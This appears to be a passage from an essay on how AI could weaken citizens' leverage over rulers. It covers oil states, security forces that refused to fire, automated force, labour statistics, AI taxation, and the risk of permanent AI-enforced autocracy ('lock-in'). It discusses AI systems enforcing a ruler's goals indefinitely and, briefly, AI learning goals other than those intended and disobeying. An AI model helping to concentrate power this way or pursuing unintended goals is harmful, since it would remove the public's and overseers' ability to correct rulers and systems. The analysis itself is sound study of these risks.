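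Oil wealth does not guarantee that rulers will be generous either. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom The Intelligence Curse quotes, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan had faced a serious rebellion and built a welfare state to prevent another, while Equatorial Guinea's president had less to fear. If they are right, even the comfort of Gulf citizens depends partly on their ability to revolt. The Intelligence Curse argues that such generosity would be unreliable once AI could find rebels early and drones could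 defeat them.

### Soldiers and police who would not fire

Rebels seldom defeat an army. More often, a government falls because the people who carry its weapons hesitate or change sides.

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, where some 8,000 police, soldiers and armed factory militiamen were waiting. Some of the militiamen had already refused to serve. Local officials asked East Berlin what to do, got no clear answer and pulled their forces back. No final order to shoot came, although the case is often remembered as a refusal to shoot. The officials chose not to risk a massacre with forces they could not fully trust, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

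In Tunisia, the police opened fire and killed more than a hundred people in the weeks before President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled in January 2011, but the army mostly did not fire. Later accounts dispute that the army's commander, General Rachid Ammar, ever received an order to shoot, though a popular story holds that he refused one. On the day Ben Ali fled, the head of a police anti-terrorism unit took his men to the airport without orders and detained members of the ruling family who were trying to leave.

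A single refusal may achieve nothing. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian declined to lead China's 38th Army into Beijing against protesters. His superiors removed and later imprisoned him, and his army took part in the killings that June under other officers. Iran's security forces also obeyed orders in January 2026, when they killed thousands of people.

Rulers have long looked for forces that will not sympathise with protesters. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy, which rules a mostly Shia population, recruited many of its police and soldiers from Pakistan and other Sunni-majority countries. In 2011 these forces cleared protesters from the capital, with Saudi troops in the country to support the monarchy, and the king kept his throne. Armed machines would take this method further, since they would have no relatives among the protesters and could not be put on trial if the government fell.

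Machines could remove this check well before they replaced every soldier. Suppose a ruler can fully trust 100 people, such as relatives and old comrades. If holding the capital takes 10,000 soldiers, he has to rely on at least 9,900 others, who may watch one another for signs of doubt. If it takes 80 operators and many machines, he can choose all the operators from the people he trusts. They could still refuse, but he would have chosen them because he expected them to obey.

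### How far force is automated

No government is known to have reached that point. AI has gone furthest in finding targets. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). People still approved the strikes, flew the aircraft and loaded the weapons. Bombing a list of buildings is also very different from controlling a city of one's own citizens.

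The war in Ukraine shows how many people a heavily automated army can still need. By early 2025, drones caused most of the casualties at the front, but nearly all of the drones had human pilots. Ukraine's armed forces had about 880,000 members and were short of soldiers.

Police have automated surveillance much more than the use of force. Cameras can recognize a face, but officers still make the arrest. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a robot that an officer controlled remotely. In 2022, San Francisco's elected supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in emergencies, then reversed the decision a week later after public protests.

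The closest thing to automated riot control may be in the West Bank. In 2022 the Associated Press reported that Israel had installed turrets in Hebron and above a Palestinian refugee camp. The turrets could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. AI tracked the targets, and soldiers decided when to fire. Soldiers can still refuse to fire a turret like this, but fewer of them have to agree, and they are kept away from the crowd.

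### What people's work is still worth

The claim about labour is easier to check, because researchers measure what AI can do and what workers earn. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. In October 2025, the best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's on 2.5 per cent of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), while two other leading models scored about 21 per cent.

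That is a very large change in thirteen months, and it is now much harder to assume that AI will remain unable to do computer work. But the index covers only self-contained projects that a freelancer can do at a desk. It leaves out nursing, building and any work that depends on regular contact with a client. It also measures what AI can do, not how employers have used it.

A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios described in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs.

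The report names AI as a possible cause but can't establish that it was the main one. The decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, probably too soon for AI to have started it. Higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic could also have contributed. The size of the gap also depends on whether the old trend would have continued.

Workers' share of income has also fallen. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of American gross domestic income, which is everything that people and companies earn from production in the country. International Business Times's *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 may be the first full year below half since records began in 1929. (Kulveit and colleagues give a figure of about 60 per cent, from a broader measure that also counts the work of the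 self-employed.)

Workers' pay can rise even if their share of income falls. If an economy doubles from 100 to 200 and workers' share drops from 50 to 40 per cent, they earn 80 instead of 50. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in all twelve rich economies it studied, including the United States, a technology that reduced labour's share would raise wages. A boom in data centres can also lower labour's share of gross income without making anyone's work less necessary, because gross income includes the money companies set aside to replace worn-out equipment, and data-centre chips need frequent replacement.

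More importantly, the share measures workers' pay rather than the damage they could do by stopping work. The people who run a country's power stations earn a tiny part of its income but could halt nearly everything else by going on strike. A general strike would still be disastrous for the American economy in 2026. Workers' leverage would be in more danger if employers could keep production going through a long strike, and none of these three figures directly measures whether they can.

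Government revenue is another sign of whether rulers need the public. The Intelligence Curse suggests watching for when rich countries' budgets start to resemble those of oil states. In 2022, company taxes provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country, while oil provides about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. By that measure, rich countries' governments were still far from being able to do without their people.

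### Receiving an income and holding power

This leverage would take time to disappear, so citizens of democracies could use their votes while they still had it. They could vote to tax AI companies, as Goldstein and Salib suggest, or to buy shares in them through a public fund like Norway's. Masi and Ricciuti's results give some reason to expect that a strong democracy could do this.

Voters might not choose larger welfare payments, however. *What is Work For?* (2026) cites research linking exposure to automation with support for right-wing populist parties, which often oppose these payments. Drago and Laine also expect competition between countries to discourage high taxes, since a country that taxed AI heavily could fall behind one that did not.

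*Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI by the amount of text it processes, urges governments to act before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to speed up research dramatically. But an early law helps only if it lasts, and a government that no longer needed its citizens could repeal the tax, or keep collecting it and stop sharing the money.

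A tax on AI could help create the problem it is meant to solve. If most revenue came from a few AI companies, the government would depend less on everyone else, like a state that had nationalised its oil. Giving citizens their own shares in the companies might work better, because the government would have to tax millions of people again. Those citizens would have some leverage if they could hide or move their money, but very little if the government could take their shares.

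The more optimistic reply is that AI could make its owners so rich that they would hardly notice the cost of keeping everyone comfortable. Dunning's explanation for Latin America supports this: where oil pays for public services, the rich resist democracy less because they have less reason to fear that poor voters will tax them. AI income might have the same effect if it went to the state, but if a small elite owned the AI, it would be the obvious thing to tax.

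As an elite grows richer, it can also more easily afford a fixed payment to the public, but it has more to lose if the public sets taxes. Suppose an elite with an income of 100 pays the public 20. If its income grows to 1,000, the same payment falls from 20 per cent of its income to 2 per cent. But if the public can vote for a tax of 25 per cent, the cost to the elite rises from 25 to 250. A very rich elite could therefore be happy to give people a good income and still have a strong reason to decide the amount itself.

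Kuwait and Alaska both share their oil wealth with residents, but only Alaska lets them choose who governs. Kuwaitis get free health care and secure public jobs, and for decades they elected the most powerful parliament in the Gulf. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The benefits continued, but citizens lost their main way to object if he later cut them.

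Alaska pays every eligible resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court later ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. In 2018 voters elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full payment. Legislators have mostly continued to pay less than the old formula would require, but voters can replace them.

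## Whether a turn to closed government could be reversed

Kuwait's emir suspended parliament for up to four years, so Kuwaitis may get it back. Some people who write about AI fear a government that would never give power back. Their term "lock-in" means a situation that stays very hard to reverse for a very long time. The worst form they discuss is stable totalitarianism, in which a totalitarian regime lasts for thousands of years or forever.

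### What permanence adds

The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four years and killed about a quarter of its people, but the survivors and their children went on to live under other governments. If a regime never ended, no generation could outlive it or correct its mistakes.

Suppose humanity will exist for another 10,000 years. A century of closed government would take up 1 per cent of that time, and a permanent regime nearly all of it. A 1 per cent chance of the permanent regime therefore means about as many expected years of closed government as a century of it that is certain to happen. This reasoning treats a year in the distant future as equal to one now. It also gives great weight to a small probability that nobody can measure.

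The economist Bryan Caplan's chapter *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), which he quotes on Econlib (2008), gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, puts the risk of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent over roughly the next century. The two estimates are closer than they look, because 5 per cent spread evenly over ten centuries is about 0.5 per cent per century. But 80,000 Hours also counts a regime that controls only one great power, and both estimates involve a lot of guesswork.

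In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence would make lock-in technically possible. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors want different things. An AI system's goals would be digital data, so an institution could keep several copies and compare them regularly. If each of three copies had a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error at a given point between two checks, the error would survive only if at least two copies failed at that point, which has a chance of about 3 in a million. AI systems with these goals could then run the army, the police and the economy for millions of years, as long as no outside power could defeat them. The paper does not argue that this is likely.

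### How autocracies have ended

A regime can survive the loss of its leader, and when an autocracy does fall, another can replace it. Geddes, Wright and Frantz collected data on 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*. About half of all regime changes led to a new autocracy.

A dictatorship usually survives its leader's death in office. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime was still intact a year later in 87 per cent of these cases, compared with 43 per cent of cases in which the leader left in some other way.

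However, a dictator's death has often changed how his regime behaves. Caplan notes on Econlib (2005) that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao's death. AI might prevent such softening, and so do more to keep a regime cruel than to keep it in power. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could help invent ways to extend a dictator's life, or keep pursuing his goals after he died.

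Splits within the elite sometimes lead to coups. Conspirators have to find one another without alerting the ruler, and software that read every general's messages would make this harder. But if machines had replaced most of the ruler's soldiers, the few people who controlled the machines could carry out a coup alone, though they would probably set up another autocracy.

Studies of facial recognition in China suggest that existing AI reduces the threat of popular revolt more than other threats to autocrats. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argued in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that the growing share of autocrats who fall to protesters could help democracy spread. If AI stops revolts but not coups, autocrats might fall nearly as often as before while fewer of their countries became democracies.

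Some autocrats lose elections they expected to win. Yahya Jammeh had ruled The Gambia for 22 years when voters rejected him in 2016, and he left only after neighbouring countries sent troops. Better polling might have led him to cancel the vote or rig it more thoroughly, but only if Gambians had told pollsters the truth.

Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany after 12 years and drove the Khmer Rouge from power. AI could prevent such a defeat only if it gave a regime a lead over its rivals, or at least made attacking it too dangerous, as nuclear weapons already do for North Korea.

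Reform from above is the hardest kind of reversal to prevent, because the reformer controls the state. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos to succeed him in Spain and made him swear loyalty to the regime's principles. After Franco died in 1975, the king helped to bring in free elections. Surveillance would not have stopped him, since the police answered to his government. Franco would have needed an AI system that kept following his orders after his death, even against his successor, which is far beyond anything a dictator has today.

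### How often democracies recover

No government has had AI that could make its rule permanent, so the best evidence comes from ordinary democratic decline. Two figures from V-Dem's researchers seem to conflict. Nord and colleagues report that 70 per cent of autocracies that start to democratise succeed. *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) found that only 23 per cent of democracies avoid breakdown once autocratisation has begun.

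These figures describe different countries moving in opposite directions. The 70 per cent is based on just ten countries that began as autocracies and were still on V-Dem's list of democratizing countries in 2025. Seven of them had become democracies. A country joins the list only after substantial gains, so the list leaves out attempts that failed early. The figure therefore doesn't measure how likely a typical autocracy is to open up.

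Boese and colleagues studied democracies from 1900 to 2019. In any year, a democracy that was not already declining had about a 2 per cent chance of starting to decline toward autocracy. Of the 84 declines that had ended by 2019, 19 stopped before democracy broke down. Strong courts were associated with a lower risk both of starting to decline and of breaking down afterwards, while wealth was associated only with a lower risk of starting to decline.

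The study stopped at the point of breakdown, but a policy brief by Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg for V-Dem (2025) looked at what happened next. About half of the democracies that broke down recovered soon afterwards. Together, the rounded figures give this picture:

| Of 100 democracies that begin to autocratize | |
|---|---|
| Avoid breakdown | about 20 |
| Break down but soon become democracies again | about 40 |
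| Break down and do not soon recover | about 40 |

The brief's own figure for democracies that avoided breakdown is lower, at 11 per cent, but it also finds that democracies most often survive by recovering after a breakdown.

Many democratic recoveries don't last. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) examined countries that had returned to democracy after a period of autocracy. Before 1994, about 82 per cent of them kept their recovered level of democracy for at least five years. Since then only Mali and Malawi have done so, and neither was still a democracy in the sixth year. Somer and McCoy (2026) applied a stricter test in *Alarm or Caution?* and found that, of 25 countries where democracy had eroded since 1990, four regained its original quality and only Sri Lanka had kept it for more than five years.

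Bianchi and colleagues explain that an autocrat leaves loyal judges and repressive laws behind, and that his successors are often glad to keep the powers he gave himself. Zambia's president Hakainde Hichilema, whom the previous government had imprisoned, won the 2021 election and promised to restore democracy. His government later stopped opposition parties from organising and passed a cybercrime law so intrusive that the American embassy warned Americans about it. V-Dem again classed Zambia as an autocracy in 2025. A new government that inherited an AI surveillance system would also be tempted to keep it.

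Speed also matters. In successful recoveries, the decline stopped after about four years on average and democracy began to return after about six. Nord and Lindberg found that, with the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy had regained its earlier level after a decline that lasted more than ten years. Older autocracies can still fall, as Portugal's dictatorship did in 1974 after 48 years. But a country that acts early can use its existing parties, courts and newspapers, which it would have to replace after so long under autocracy.

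Opponents find it hardest to agree in the early years, when they are still unsure how serious the threat is. Somer and McCoy describe a 2010 Turkish referendum on 26 constitutional changes. Most of the changes extended people's rights, but several allowed the government to fill the courts with its supporters. Many democrats voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". If AI helped a government weaken its opponents faster, they would have less time to settle such disagreements.

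### What a small yearly risk implies

If a regime has the same chance *p* of ending every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Yearly chance of ending | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 2% | practically zero |
| 2% | 13% | about 2 in a billion |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

The top row uses the average risk that Frantz and colleagues found for dictatorships between 2001 and 2017. Geddes and colleagues' 280 regimes lasted 4,587 years in total, so their average risk was at most about 6 per cent a year. A regime with a risk of 2 per cent a year is therefore more durable than most.

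To reduce the risk from 2 to 0.1 per cent, AI would have to prevent 19 out of every 20 collapses. Protests and coups together caused about a third of the collapses between 2001 and 2017. If AI had prevented only those, a 2 per cent risk would have fallen to about 1.4 per cent, and the chance of lasting a century would have risen from 13 to 25 per cent. A regime that hoped to last a thousand years would also have to deal with wars, lost elections and reformers.

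An average can hide a few very durable regimes, though. Suppose half of all regimes have a 0.1 per cent risk of ending each year and the other half have a 3.9 per cent risk. The average risk is still 2 per cent at the start, but 46 per cent of the regimes would last a century. AI would need to protect only one very powerful regime for lock-in to happen.

A country can also remain closed for much longer than any one regime lasts. If each autocracy has a 2 per cent chance of falling each year, and half of those that fall are replaced by another autocracy, the country has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a democracy each year. It then has a 37 per cent chance of going a century without democracy.

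Waiting to see which regimes survive would take too long to show whether AI had cut the yearly risk of collapse to 0.1 per cent. If ten dictatorships used advanced AI and all lasted ten years, that would prove little, because it would happen 13 per cent of the time even if each one's yearly risk were still 2 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below 0.1 per cent, researchers would need about 3,000 combined years of rule without a collapse. All 92 of today's autocracies would have to survive for more than 32 years to reach that total.

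Researchers could learn more quickly by studying each cause of collapse separately. They could check whether governments that adopted AI faced fewer coup attempts than similar governments that did not, or survived military defeats that would normally have brought them down. So far they have good evidence only about protests, and no effect yet measured comes close to a twentyfold reduction in the risk of collapse.

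### Why a permanent regime might fail

Even some people who take lock-in seriously think the case for it is weak. Holden Karnofsky argued that this century could decide humanity's future, partly because AI might make societies stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues later gave a much more detailed argument, but it assumes a dominant institution and AI that reliably does what that institution wants.

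Rival states could prevent any institution from becoming dominant. They would have strong reasons to resist a regime that sought to rule the world, and they could use AI too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip supply across democratic countries, so that no single government controls them. Caplan fears that a world government set up to deal with global dangers would have no rivals to check it. However, rivals are a better safeguard against world conquest than against dictatorship at home. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 despite having powerful enemies.

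A ruler would also depend on the people who build and run his AI. Chips wear out, power stations need repairs, and engineers know how to disable the systems they maintain. These people could demand a share of power or overthrow him. But they would be a small group and might use their leverage only for themselves. Their leverage would also shrink if AI could make its own chips and repair its own machines.

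Finally, the AI might not obey. Keeping perfect copies of a goal is useless if the developers specified the wrong goal or the system learned a different one from what they intended. Developers cannot yet guarantee that a system will behave as they want in situations unlike those in its training, and a thousand years would bring many such situations. Disobedience would not necessarily free anyone, but the risk of it would lead a cautious dictator to keep people who could switch the AI off, and they could also do so to remove him.
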